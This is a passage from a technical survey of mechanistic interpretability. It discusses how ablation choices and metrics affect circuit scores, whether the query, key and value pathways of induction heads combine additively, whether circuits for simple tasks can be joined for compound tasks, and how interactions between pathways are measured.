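The same ablation can also look harmless or severe depending on the measure of behaviour. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, ablated attention heads used for the IOI task in OLMoE 1B-7B, a language model that sends each token through a few of its many MLPs. The full model ranked the right name first among all tokens on 58.6% of prompts. Ablating five S-inhibition heads barely changed this accuracy (it rose by 0.6 percentage points) but cut the average logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. Ablating five name movers lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points.

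The S-inhibition heads account for about three quarters of the behaviour when it is measured by the logit difference between the two names, but none of it when it is measured by accuracy. Xu concludes that the name movers determine which name scores higher and the S-inhibition heads determine by how much. On about 41% of prompts, a function word or punctuation mark outranked both names, which lowers accuracy but doesn't affect the logit difference. Accuracy also changes only when the top token changes, so removing one pathway can greatly reduce the logit difference without affecting accuracy until a second pathway is removed too.

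A metric that sets only a minimum output can be even more misleading. Dhawan tried counting a set of connections as successful if its output on one clip exceeded 80% of the full model's, with no upper limit. The search then found passing sets of two to eight connections. In some measurements, the output was over a thousand times the normal value, because removing most of the network can also remove what keeps the output small. On the eight-clip test, these sets passed on at most two clips.

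An average recovery score can hide failures on individual prompts, whether their scores are too high or too low. In the IOI tests by Miller and colleagues, some single prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, and scores for even the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. Small denominators can explain the extreme scores, but they explain the spread in the middle half less easily. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* gives a reason to expect some of this variation. When GPT-2 small chose between singular and plural verbs, the most important edges fell into two groups depending on the sentence template, with almost no edges in common. A circuit could therefore fit one group of templates well and the other badly, and the average over both would hide the difference.

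### Does the ablation define the question?

A common reply is that different ablations answer different questions, so their scores needn't agree. Miller and colleagues support this with models whose circuits are known because a program called Tracr compiles them from code instead of training them. One such model outputs, at each position, the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. One of its heads uses the tokens' positions, which it receives through an edge from the input. Positions are the same in every prompt, so the circuit must include this edge under zero ablation, but not when the replacement values come from another prompt.

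Earlier researchers compared the results of three circuit-finding methods with a reference circuit based on zero ablation, although the methods themselves ablated with values from other prompts. The methods seemed to fall short. Miller and colleagues instead used a reference circuit based on the same kind of ablation as the methods, and adapted all three methods to work with edges. With these changes, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

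The reply works well for a choice like this, where each ablation corresponds to something a researcher might want to know. It works less well for the number of prompts in an average, since a small sample only gives a noisier estimate of the same value. It also doesn't justify using averages from the same clip in the fly experiment. Those averages test whether a few connections can reproduce the output while the rest of the network still carries the answer, and it is hard to see why a researcher would want to know that.

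More than one ablation method can fit a clear question. Suppose a researcher wants to know what a pathway does when the rest of the model has no information about the prompt. A component outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 2, or 0 if it doesn't. The pathway supplies 1, and the ablated parts supply 0 on half of the counterfactual prompts and 4 on the other half. Mean ablation replaces the ablated parts' values with their average, 2, so the component receives 3 and outputs 1. If the ablated parts instead take their values from one counterfactual prompt at a time, the component receives 1 or 5 and outputs 0 or 3, which averages 1.5. Both methods fit the researcher's question, but they give different results because the component is nonlinear.

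Changing the ablation can alter how much each part of a circuit appears to matter, while the set of most important parts stays fairly stable. Dhawan measured the effect of ablating each of the 604 connection classes and compared the results with those of a fast approximation. When the approximation assumed zero ablation but the measurements used averages from other clips, the two had a rank correlation of only 0.13. An approximation designed for those averages reached 0.87. Both versions still separated the 20 most important connections from the rest well, scoring 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Additivity depends on the sizes of the effects, so the result of an additivity test may change with the ablation. A researcher can at least repeat the measurements with a second ablation, as Li and Subramani did when they followed zero ablation with mean ablation.

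In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a score at least picks the better of two circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. They judged its real quality by the share of new prompts on which it gave the full model's answer or, in a task about completing a span of years, a valid later year. For this second measure, they always took replacement values from other prompts.

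When the score used the same kind of ablation, the worse circuit scored higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on which of four search methods produced the circuits. The losses were small, averaging 0.9 to 2 percentage points. With 100 test prompts and three counterfactuals for each, a loss of one point is three answers out of 300, so some of these reversals could be chance. The worse circuit scored higher about as often when the score used logit or probability differences.

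Zero ablation did far worse on some tasks. Geng and colleagues made circuits by editing the published circuit for the years task, and for these the rate of wrong preferences rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the preferred circuits were on average 26 points worse. This is partly what we would expect if the reply is right, because the score and the measure of quality now used different ablations. Someone who took zero ablation as the standard might equally conclude that the other ablation gives the wrong ranking.

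Geng and colleagues then selected 100 pairs that the score ranked wrongly on two separate sets of prompts. For each pair, they left both circuits unchanged and tried restoring normal values on up to 50 combinations of connections outside them. In 96 pairs, at least one combination reversed the wrong ranking on both sets. In 60, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough, typically the inputs to a single component. If the same restorations also reversed correct rankings, this would be weaker evidence that the replacement values had caused the errors. Either way, what one component receives from outside the circuits can change which of the two ranks higher.

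## Do the query, key and value pathways of an induction head add up?

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured the three pathways into the query, key and value of an induction head, first separately and then together. They used the same model, texts, ablation and metric throughout.

### The minimal account of induction

Induction is predicting [B] after a text of the form [A][B]...[A]. For example, after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 gives a high probability to "athan" as the next token, because "athan" followed the earlier "N".

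Elhage and colleagues explained this with two kinds of head that also appear in the IOI circuit, though they noted that more complex mechanisms were possible. A previous-token head copies information about the first [A] one place forward, to [B]. The query of an induction head at the second [A] then matches this information in the key at [B], so the induction head attends to [B] and raises the logit of [B].

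This account makes a claim about each input of the induction head:

- The value depends only on the token [B], directly from the embedding.
- The query depends only on the second [A], also directly from the embedding.
- The key depends only on the output of the previous-token head.

### Three claims, separately and together

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested these claims in a model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs, trained on web pages from the OpenWebText collection. From the attention patterns, they took head 0.0 to be the previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 to be induction heads. They ran the model on the first 300 tokens of 100,000 new texts and recorded its loss on each next token.

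For a baseline, they fed a random other text to every path through the two induction heads and left all other paths alone. This changed the loss per token by an average of 0.702 in absolute value. They computed the proportion explained from this baseline, so it measures how well a set of paths accounts for the two heads' contribution, not for the whole model.

To test the value claim, they fed the random text into every path that reaches the value through a layer-0 head, and left the query and key intact. This test is easier to pass than one that keeps only the value pathway intact, because the head still attends to the right token.

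The value claim explained 64.1% of the effect, the query claim 48.7% and the key claim about 53%. When the researchers imposed all three restrictions at once, the score fell to 28.2%. The minimal account, which combines the three claims, is therefore much worse than their separate scores would suggest.

### What the minimal account leaves out

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then added paths in three steps. They first added paths through layer-0 heads that attend to their own position. Such a head outputs a transformed copy of the token at that position, so an induction head can read the token from this copy as well as from the embedding. Adding these paths raised the value score to 86.2% and the query score to 72.6%. For the key, the researchers allowed all eight layer-0 heads to contribute, but only information from the token just before [B]. The key score barely changed, at 55.8%. The joint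 score rose to 48.6%.

The weak key score suggested that tokens further back also matter. Head 0.6, for example, attends to several recent tokens, which would let the model match a longer pattern such as [A1][A2][B]...[A1][A2]. Letting the query and key each depend on three tokens raised the joint score to 55.2%.

For the last step, the researchers looked at individual tokens where the restricted model's loss differed from the original's. The restricted model did worse on words such as "Newport" when they had already appeared in the text. The researchers proposed that head 1.5 also does what they call parroting, which means raising the score of earlier tokens that tend to recur, whether or not the words before them match. To do this, the head has to recognise [B] itself through its key, which the induction account doesn't allow. Adding the paths from [B] to that key brought the joint score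 to 73.5%.

Keeping more paths usually raises a score, so the increase is only modest evidence of parroting. The attention patterns are better evidence, since head 1.5 repeatedly attends to names such as "Brazil" in different contexts. The researchers also scored the three-token account on two subsets of the data. It explained 76% of the effect on tokens where induction helps, but 46% on uncommon tokens that had appeared before. These percentages are not comparable with the 55.2% above, because this analysis has a baseline of 0.432 on the full data instead of 0.702. The baselines probably differ because this analysis covers only head 1.5, although the paper doesn't specify this.

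Heads with several functions also occur in larger models. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku with three unrelated behaviours. It attends from the end of a year to its beginning (the model reads 1776 as "1" and "776"), from one piece of a long word to another, and from one line break to the previous one. An account of such a head based on a single task would not explain its behaviour on most other text, however well the head's pathways combined on that task.

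### Can the separate scores predict the joint score?

Two simple rules might predict the joint score. The first adds up the unexplained percentages and subtracts the total from 100%. For the initial claims, these are 35.9%, 51.3% and 46.7%, which sum to 133.9% and give a joint score of −33.9%, which looks impossible. The second rule multiplies the proportions explained, which assumes that each restriction preserves a fixed fraction of what remains after the others.

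| Claims | Value | Query | Key | Joint score if unexplained parts add | Joint score if proportions multiply | Measured joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | −33.9% | 16.6% | 28.2% |
| After the first step | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 14.6% | 34.9% | 48.6% |

Both rules predict too low a score in both rows. Neither had to hold, partly because the metric uses absolute differences. Suppose that, on some token, restricting the value raises the loss by 1 and restricting the query lowers it by 1. Each restriction counts as an unexplained effect of 1, but if their effects add, restricting both leaves the loss unchanged. The unexplained parts can therefore sum to more than the unexplained part when both are restricted, even if the pathways are additive on every token.

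Interactions can raise or lower the joint score. If a bad query already makes the head attend to the wrong token, a bad key may do little further harm. But if the two inputs work as an OR gate, so that either one is enough, restricting them does harm only when both are restricted.

The product rule also depends on which tokens each restriction affects. Suppose two restrictions each eliminate the induction effect on half of the tokens and do nothing on the rest, so each scores 50%. The joint score is 50% if they affect the same half and 0% if they affect opposite halves. It equals the product, 25%, only if the two halves overlap as much as they would by chance.

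In this model, the query and key restrictions seem to overlap heavily. After the first step, restricting the query alone lowered the result by 27.4 points. Restricting it when the key was already restricted lowered the result by only 3.3 points, from 55.8% to 52.5%. Restricting the value as well then lowered it by another 3.9 points, compared with 13.8 when only the value was restricted. The overlap between query and key makes sense because both inputs help pick out the right token, but part of it may come from rises and falls in the loss that cancel out.

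An earlier experiment, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, found a different pattern in what appears to be the same model. It looked only at contexts ending in a token after which induction is usually helpful, and it compared average losses, so rises on some texts could cancel falls on others. Replacing the induction heads' output raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the scores are fractions of that gap.

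The initial claims scored 90% for the value, 51% for the query and 79% for the key. Multiplying these scores gives 36%, and subtracting the unexplained parts from 100% gives 20%. The measured joint score was 35%. The product stayed within two points of the joint score through five rounds of refinement, which raised the joint score to as much as 91%. Only the initial claims clearly separate the two rules, which give almost the same answer when all the separate scores are high, so most of these rounds are weak evidence for the product rule.

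So the product rule worked well in one experiment and was off by 12 to 14 points in the other. The experiments differ in their tokens, metric and exact claims, and the published scores aren't enough to tell which difference matters most. In both, the minimal account did poorly as a whole, with joint scores of 28% and 35%. Some researchers who had studied induction heads earlier guessed about 35% when asked, so they evidently didn't regard the minimal account as complete.

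### What later work adds

Barez and colleagues still describe the two-head circuit as sufficient for induction in a small two-layer model. That may be right for an artificial sequence such as their example, ABCAB. The low joint scores are for ordinary text, where the heads' behavior is harder to explain. Training data seems to matter too. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) trained a model only on a synthetic matching and copying task, and the model developed the minimal circuit, with previous-token heads in one layer and induction heads in the next.

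Other studies support the longer context. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) found that some induction heads respond to long matching passages and others to short ones. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) varied the length of the match in small diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. The benefit of repetition was 2.28 nats (units of log-probability) with one matching neighbour on each side and 4.29 with two, and further neighbours added almost nothing.

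The value pathway is still the simplest of the three. Luger and colleagues studied an induction head that matches rhymes, attending from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The query and key matched a vowel sound instead of a token, but the value copied the line break as in ordinary induction.

Work on larger models suggests that a pathway containing both sides of a query-key match is a more natural unit than the query or key pathway alone. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a second mention of "Aunt Mary Sue" after "Aunt Mary". Two matches contributed to the attention score. In one, the query represented "Mary" and the key represented "the token after Mary". In the other, both represented the name of an aunt or uncle. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt, contributed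 little. Because an attention score is a sum of products, the two matches add within the score (though not necessarily in the output), whereas the query and key of a single match multiply.

Catruna and Radoi tested two pathways of roughly this kind. One begins with a previous-token head and the other with a next-token head, and each feeds its own induction heads through both query and key. With text visible on both sides of the hidden token, the induction score in two-layer models was close to the sum of the two one-sided scores. Ablating the two early heads one at a time gave a fairly similar result, with losses that summed to 104–117% of the full score in two-layer models. The losses overlapped more in three-layer models, where they summed to 114–134%. Catruna and Radoi attribute the excess over 100% to damage that both ablations do to the same copying step.

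They also wrote prompts in which the left context supported one answer and the right context another. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability, and ablating either early head made the models favour the other pathway's answer. Each pathway can therefore work when the other supports a different answer, unlike the inputs to an AND gate. This doesn't show that a pathway has the same effect whether the other agrees or disagrees.

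In models trained on more varied text, a single previous-token head can matter little. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) ablated groups of heads in GPT-2 small and measured how much less the model benefited from repetition in random text. The groups came from a set of 30 heads that appeared, from their weights, to be closely connected.

| Heads ablated | Benefit lost |
|---|---|
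| Five induction heads | 60.8% |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1.9% |
| The other 24 heads | 13.5% |
| Head 4.11 and the other 24 | 72.9% |
| All 30 | 94.7% |

Ablating head 4.11 causes a large loss only when the other 24 heads are ablated too, presumably because some of them can supply similar information. Under the minimal account, we would expect a large loss from ablating head 4.11 alone, because it has the strongest connection to the keys of all five induction heads. The losses from ablating the induction heads and these 25 heads separately sum to 133.7%, well above the joint loss of 94.7%. Whether the separate losses sum to more or less than the joint loss therefore depends on how we group the heads.

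*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) ablated eight or nine previous-token heads together in three models with at most about a billion active parameters per token, and induction accuracy fell to 0.3% or less. This fits the idea of a shared role, but accuracy was at most 4.8% before ablation, and in one model ablating a random set of heads caused most of the same drop.

Testing paths separately can also miss a combination that works. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) rounded the internal values of Qwen3-4B to low precision, then restored the original values along chosen paths. For induction, restoring some single paths helped, including those from an early head to the queries and keys of later heads. For a retrieval task, restoring a single head or a single connection between heads never helped, and for several connections it made performance worse.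 Restoring 30 heads together recovered 71% of the performance lost to rounding.

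## Can circuits found for simple tasks be joined to perform a compound task?

The three inputs of an induction head are pathways within one behaviour, and they meet in the same head. Joining circuits from *different* tasks is harder. Researchers find each circuit with its own prompts and often its own replacement values, and the output of one circuit may not be in a form that the other can use. To reverse a string and then repeat the result, for example, a model has to pass the reversed string to the components that repeat it. Keeping both circuits makes both sets of components available, but doesn't ensure that the reversed string reaches the second set.

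The simplest method is to keep every component in either circuit (their union), ablate the rest, and test the model on a new task.

### Ten string-editing circuits

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters to perform ten operations on strings of symbols. *Copy* returns the string unchanged, *echo* adds a second copy of the last symbol, *repeat* gives the whole string twice, *reverse* reverses it, *swap* exchanges the first and last symbols, and *shift* moves the first symbol to the end. The other four operations take two strings and either join them or delete one. The model got between 83% and 100% of answers exactly right, depending on the operation.

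To find a circuit for each operation, the researchers put gates like Senthil Kumar's on every output value of every attention and MLP module, instead of on edges. A closed gate replaces its value with the average of that value over prompts for the same operation. Each gate's openness is σ(*βs*), where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, *s* is a number learned for that gate, and *β* grows during the search until every gate is practically open or closed. The search keeps the model's weights fixed and penalises both differences from the full model's output and the total openness of the gates. On four small models compiled with Tracr, this method recovered the known circuits exactly.

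The size of a circuit depends on how heavily the search penalises open gates. For copy, different penalties gave circuits ranging from 2% of the values, which matched the full model poorly, to 30%, which matched it almost perfectly. With the penalties Mondorf and colleagues chose, copy had the smallest circuit (13%) and *prepend*, which puts the second string before the first, had the largest (39%).

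The circuits for three related operations, reverse, swap and shift, overlap. Each contains about 16% of the values, and any two share 36% to 42% of the values that either contains, compared with about 9% for two random sets of that size.

However, overlap was a poor guide to what a circuit can do. The reverse circuit contains 57% of the copy circuit but never copied strings correctly, while the repeat circuit contains 42% and copied them correctly 90% of the time. Each of the other circuits contains only about half of the copy circuit, although Mondorf and colleagues describe it as largely embedded in them.

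### Joining two of the circuits

In a union, a gate is open if it is open in either circuit. The values behind the closed gates still need replacements, and Mondorf and colleagues always used the averages from the first circuit's task. The union of repeat and reverse therefore differs from the union of reverse and repeat. Both keep the same components, but the first replaces everything else with averages from repeat prompts, and the second with averages from reverse prompts. If the replacements were zeros, the order wouldn't matter.

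| Union | First circuit's own task, alone → in union | Second circuit's own task, alone → in union | A task the union did better than either circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat + reverse | 86% → 69% | 96% → 10% | Echo: 6% and 0% → 78% |
| Swap + reverse | 94% → 60% | 96% → 45% | Shift: 7% and 0% → 33% |
| Swap + repeat | 94% → 84% | 86% → 0% | Reverse: 27% and 12% → 56% |
| Reverse + echo | 96% → 80% | 93% → 6% | Shift: 0% and 0% → 15% |
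| Shift + echo | 95% → 56% | 93% → 46% | Copy: 16% and 83% → 94% |

The most striking result is that the repeat and reverse circuits together performed echo 78% of the time, although neither could do so alone. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding the second circuit shifts the first circuit's activations towards a state from which the model can perform a different operation, though it performs the original one less well. A more specific explanation is that each circuit may supply part of the answer, since the answer to an echo prompt is the first half of the answer to repeat, followed by the first symbol of the answer to reverse.

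The union might also succeed just because it is bigger. Judging from the reported sizes and overlap, it contains nearly 30% of the model's values, about twice as many as the echo circuit. The full model performs echo almost perfectly, so restoring any large part of it might help. To test this, a researcher could combine the repeat circuit with randomly chosen values instead of the reverse circuit, keeping the number added in each layer the same.

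The union of the swap and repeat circuits is a partial control, because it also adds a second circuit to repeat. It performed echo only 13% of the time, which suggests that the reverse circuit contributes something specific. But that union used averages from swap prompts, so the comparison changes both the added components and the replacement values.

In all five unions, the second circuit's task lost more accuracy than the first's. We would expect this if the replacement values matter a great deal, since they always come from the first task. The clearest case is the union of swap and repeat, which scored zero on repeat even though it contains every component of a circuit that scores 86% alone. Either the swap components or the averages from swap prompts interfere. Testing the same union with averages from repeat prompts would help show which.

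If the union of two simple-task circuits fails at the compound task, that is weak evidence that the model uses a separate circuit for that task. The union can fail even when it contains every necessary component. It can also fail because it lacks a few components that carry results from one circuit to the other, in which case the model may well reuse both circuits.

None of these tasks is a compound of the other two, either. Echo is not repeat followed by reverse, and no test prompt required two different operations in sequence. The tests show that a union of circuits can acquire an ability, but not that it can apply one operation to the result of another.

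### Compound proofs and bridge nodes

In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) used tasks with a clearer compound structure. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to write the next command in short logical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. In a simple task, the model has proofs of *p* and *q* and must prove "*p* and *q*". In a compound task, it has the same two proofs and must prove "(*p* and *q*) or *r*". It has no proof of *r*, so it must write the command for "and" inside the command for "or".

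The researchers found circuits for the simple and compound tasks by a similar search, using replacement values averaged over examples from all nine tasks. For each compound task, they then kept only the union of the circuits for the simple tasks that make it up. In an ordinary dense model, this preserved 92.6% of the correct predictions on average. Random sets with the same number of components in each layer preserved 29.8%.

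Sheng and Fu also kept unions of the *wrong* simple-task circuits, and these preserved 77.4%. About three quarters of the advantage over random sets therefore didn't depend on having the right circuits. They attribute this to features that all the tasks share, such as their format. The 15-percentage-point difference between right and wrong circuits is better evidence that the compound tasks reuse the simple circuits than the 63-point difference between right circuits and random sets.

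They also looked at which components appear in the compound-task circuits but not in the simple-task ones. They call these components bridge nodes. In each of four models, they ablated all the bridge nodes at once and left the rest of the model intact. Two of the models are dense and two are sparse, meaning that training held 75% of the weights at zero. One dense and one sparse model had only supervised training, and the other two also had reinforcement learning on compound tasks.

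| Goal | Sparse, with reinforcement learning | Dense, with reinforcement learning | Sparse, supervised only | Dense, supervised only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (*p* and *q*) or *r* | 100% → 93% | 53.5% → 53.5% | 85.5% → 85.5% | 53.5% → 53.5% |
| (*p* or *q*) and *r* | 99.5% → 94% | 99% → 77% | 99.5% → 98.5% | 100% → 62% |
| (*p* and *q*) or (*r* and *s*) | 99% → 46% | 53.5% → 4.5% | 85% → 84.5% | 53.5% → 36% |
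| (*p* and *q*) and *r* | 99.5% → 40.5% | 99.5% → 99% | 99.5% → 0% | 99.5% → 0% |
| (*p* or *q*) or *r* | 97.5% → 29.5% | 30% → 30% | 70% → 70% | 30.5% → 30% |

In the sparse model with reinforcement learning, accuracy fell on all five compound tasks, while accuracy on the corresponding simple tasks stayed between 99.5% and 100%. We would expect this if the bridge nodes connect the simple circuits. In the other models, many effects were small or absent, although both supervised models lost all their accuracy on "(*p* and *q*) and *r*". The supervised models and those trained with reinforcement learning had different training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

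A node can meet the definition of a "bridge" without connecting the circuits for the simple tasks. In the dense model with reinforcement learning, the circuit for "(*p* and *q*) or *r*" had nearly 54,000 bridge nodes, about two thirds of the candidates, and ablating them changed nothing. Most of them are probably there because the search failed to exclude them. Other bridge nodes might belong to the simple tasks too, but the search left them out of those circuits because something else could perform the same function.

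The two experiments are also hard to reconcile. Both remove the bridge nodes and keep the simple-task circuits. In the sparse model with reinforcement learning, removing the bridge nodes alone left an average accuracy of about 61% on the compound tasks, yet keeping only the simple-task circuits preserved 92% of predictions in the corresponding sparse models. The second test removes much more, so we would normally expect it to hurt performance more. However, the first figure comes from one training run, while the second is an average over three. Components outside both sets may also hurt performance when the bridge nodes are missing.

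### Matching the size of an ablation

Because bridge sets vary greatly in size, Sheng and Fu compared equal numbers of bridge and non-bridge nodes of the same type, from the same layers and with similar scores in the circuit search. The subsets were smaller than the full bridge sets because there weren't always enough matching non-bridge nodes.

In the sparse model with reinforcement learning, ablating the non-bridge nodes did far more damage than ablating the bridge nodes. On "(*p* and *q*) or *r*", for example, accuracy fell to between 1% and 8.5%, compared with about 97% after ablating the same number of bridge nodes. But ablating the non-bridge nodes also reduced accuracy on the simple tasks to 25% or less, while ablating the bridge nodes had almost no effect on those tasks. The bridge nodes' effects are therefore more specific to compound tasks, but the nodes are not unusually important.

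Sheng and Fu measured this by subtracting the average loss on the simple tasks from the loss on the compound task for each of the two kinds of nodes. In this model, the bridge nodes were more selective by 12 to 17 percentage points on three tasks, about equally selective on one, and less selective by 11 points on "(*p* or *q*) and *r*".

This measure can be misleading when the model is already bad at the compound task. In the dense model with reinforcement learning, the bridge nodes for "(*p* or *q*) or *r*" scored as 70 points more selective, although ablating the full set had no effect. The model solved only 30% of these compound problems but nearly all the simple ones. Ablating non-bridge nodes could therefore lower accuracy by at most 30 points on the compound task but by up to 100 on the simple tasks. This makes the non-bridge nodes look strongly *unselective*, and the bridge nodes scored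 well only because they were compared with them.

Sheng and Fu also found that reinforcement learning produced the largest gains on compound tasks in the two training conditions with the largest bridge fractions, 34% and 16% of the circuit. But the condition with 34% gained 25 points and the one with 16% gained 31, so a larger bridge fraction doesn't always mean a larger gain.

### Simple heads in larger language models

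Xu looked for something similar in three language models trained on ordinary text (Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B), without joining any circuits. Xu asked whether attention heads with a simple, recognisable pattern also matter for four tasks that seem to require several steps: IOI, naming a year later than a given one, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which of two people lives in which city.

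Previous-token heads are a good test because their job is simple. Ablating them lowered accuracy on IOI by 82 percentage points in Pythia, but raised it by 6 points in OLMo and 26 in OLMoE. In OLMoE, however, ablating them lowered accuracy on the other tasks by 58 points on sequences, 38 on cities and 6 on years. Knowing what a head does in a simple task is therefore not enough to predict whether a given model will use it in a compound one.

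Some heads that appeared relevant were harmful. Xu picked five heads in Pythia that attend to the right city in the recall task, and ablating them raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Most of these heads mainly attend to the first token of the text, which may interfere with recall. A union of circuits that includes heads like these could fail even if it contains all the useful parts.

For many of these groups, Xu also ablated ten random sets of the same number of heads in the same layers. This comparison matters most for heads in the first layer, where ablating random heads can also greatly reduce performance. In OLMo, ablating the five heads selected for continuing sequences lowered performance by 81 points, but ablating five random heads from that layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average.

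In one case, Xu ablated two groups together. On IOI in Pythia, ablating five name movers raised accuracy by 7 points, and ablating five S-inhibition heads lowered it by 33. Ablating all ten lowered it by 53 points, about twice the 26-point drop we would get by adding the separate effects. The average logit difference fell from 4.00 to −0.47, so the model slightly favored the wrong name. Xu concludes that these late heads form a second route to the answer, alongside the one that depends on previous-token heads. A random set of ten heads would be a useful comparison, since the controls for the separate groups had only five.

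### A circuit that composes functions

A model might not need to join circuits. In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) studied a small transformer that applies functions defined in its prompt. Suppose the prompt gives A = red, B = blue and D = pink, and then an example of a function S: "B S D = pink blue pink". S returns the second argument, then the first, then the second again, so the answer to "A S B" is "blue red blue". The model answered 94% of such questions correctly on combinations of definitions that were not in its training data.

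Tang and colleagues traced this ability to two pathways that meet at one attention head. The first labels each color with the position of its symbol in the question, so red gets position 1 and blue gets position 3 (the function symbol is in position 2). The second determines from the example which positions the answer should use, here 3, 1, 3. The first pathway feeds that head's key and the second feeds its query. The head attends to the color whose position matches and copies it to the output.

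To find the first pathway, the researchers ablated all but one encoder head at a time, held the output head's query at its normal value, and measured how often the output head still attended to the right color. This identified two heads in series. The same method didn't work for the second pathway, because its heads supply different information. One finds the position of the argument and another finds that of the function symbol, and the model apparently needs both to work out the argument's place in the expression. The position information still reached the output head's query when the researchers kept only these two encoder heads, but ablating either one disrupted it.

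These tests show that each pathway carries the right information, but not that the two pathways alone would produce the right answers. To test how the pathways work together, the researchers also swapped the position labels of two symbols at the start of the first pathway and left the second unchanged. If the output head works by matching positions, the swap should make it attend to one particular wrong color. It did, while randomly shuffling the positions had no such systematic effect.

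This is more informative than a successful union because it predicts a particular mistake from the proposed way the pathways combine. The effect on the final answer was weaker, with accuracy falling from 94% to 76%. Two other heads also contribute to the output, and removing any single head from the model did little harm.

The model has no separate circuit for the function S. When Tang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the function from the model's internal values, the classifiers did no better than chance. The same heads apply every function, using the positions they read from the example. A search for one circuit per function would presumably find the same heads each time, so joining the circuits would add nothing.

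This flexibility has narrow limits. When the researchers wrote "S A B" instead of "A S B", accuracy fell to chance, because the model relies on the function symbol being in second place. Similarly, after reinforcement learning, the proof-writing models trained on both simple and compound tasks averaged 96% on familiar kinds of problem but only 0.4% on more deeply nested ones.

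## How is the interaction between two pathways measured?

When Xu ablated two groups of heads together in Pythia, accuracy fell about twice as much as expected from ablating each group separately. Measuring this interaction between the two groups takes four runs of the model, whose scores are combined into one number. The sign of this number is easy to misread, because some papers calculate it from scores and others from losses.

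### Four runs and one number

Call the pathways A and B. One run keeps both, one keeps only A, one keeps only B and one keeps neither, while everything else stays in the same state. With B ablated, keeping A changes the score by

score(A kept) − score(neither kept).

With B kept, keeping A changes it by

score(both kept) − score(B kept).

If the pathways are additive, these two changes are equal. The interaction is the amount by which keeping B increases A's effect:

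interaction = score(both kept) − score(A kept) − score(B kept) + score(neither kept).

Swapping A and B leaves the formula unchanged, so the interaction is also the amount by which keeping A increases B's effect. A positive interaction means that the pathways depend on each other, and a negative one means that they overlap.

Suppose the model scores 3.5 with both pathways, 2 with only A, 1.5 with only B and 0.5 with neither. Keeping A adds 1.5 when B is ablated and 2 when B is kept, so the interaction is 0.5. Someone who skipped the run with neither pathway might wrongly conclude that the pathways are additive, because 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. Recovery scores avoid this mistake because they subtract the score with neither pathway. Here A recovers 50%, B recovers 33% and the pair recovers 100%, which is 17 percentage points more than the sum of the two. That difference is the interaction divided by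 the total effect of 3.

All four runs should use the same replacement values. If a set of values raises every score by the same amount, the increase cancels because the formula adds two scores and subtracts two. For this reason, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues use the same random replacements in all four runs in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026). They prove that this reduces noise if the scores of runs that differ in one pathway vary together strongly enough compared with those of runs that differ in both.

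The interaction also depends on the units of the score. Suppose that each pathway adds 2 to the logit difference regardless of the other, so the interaction in logits is zero. If the logit difference is −4 with neither pathway, the probability of the right answer (out of the two) is 2% with neither pathway, 12% with one and 50% with both. The interaction in probability is then +28 percentage points. If the logit difference starts at 0 instead, the probabilities are 50%, 88% and 98%, and the interaction is −28 points. Measured in probability, the same two pathways seem to depend on each other in the first case and to overlap in the second, which is a good reason to measure interactions in logits.

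### Two tests that share a run

If A and B together make up everything that varies between the normal and counterfactual prompts, then the keep-only test of A and the knock-out test of B are the same run, because ablating everything except A means ablating B. In the example above, this run gives a score of 2, which is a recovery of 50% for A and a loss of 50% for B. The recovery and the loss always sum to 100%, so reporting both doesn't add any evidence.

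Keeping only one pathway and then removing that same pathway does add evidence. Keeping only A recovers 50% of the total effect, but removing A lowers the score from 3.5 to 1.5, a loss of 67% of that effect. The 17-point difference is again the interaction. One path in the earlier four-path example recovered 0% when kept alone but caused a 25% loss when removed, so it has a positive interaction with the rest of the network.

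In a real model, other components usually vary too. Keeping only A ablates those components, while knocking out B leaves them intact, so the two tests can give different results even if A and B don't interact.

### AND, OR and sums

Three simple cases show how the four scores relate to noising and denoising. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both pathways are kept, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is kept, and a sum counts how many are kept.

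| | Neither kept | Only A kept | Only B kept | Both kept | Interaction | Loss from noising A | Gain from denoising A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

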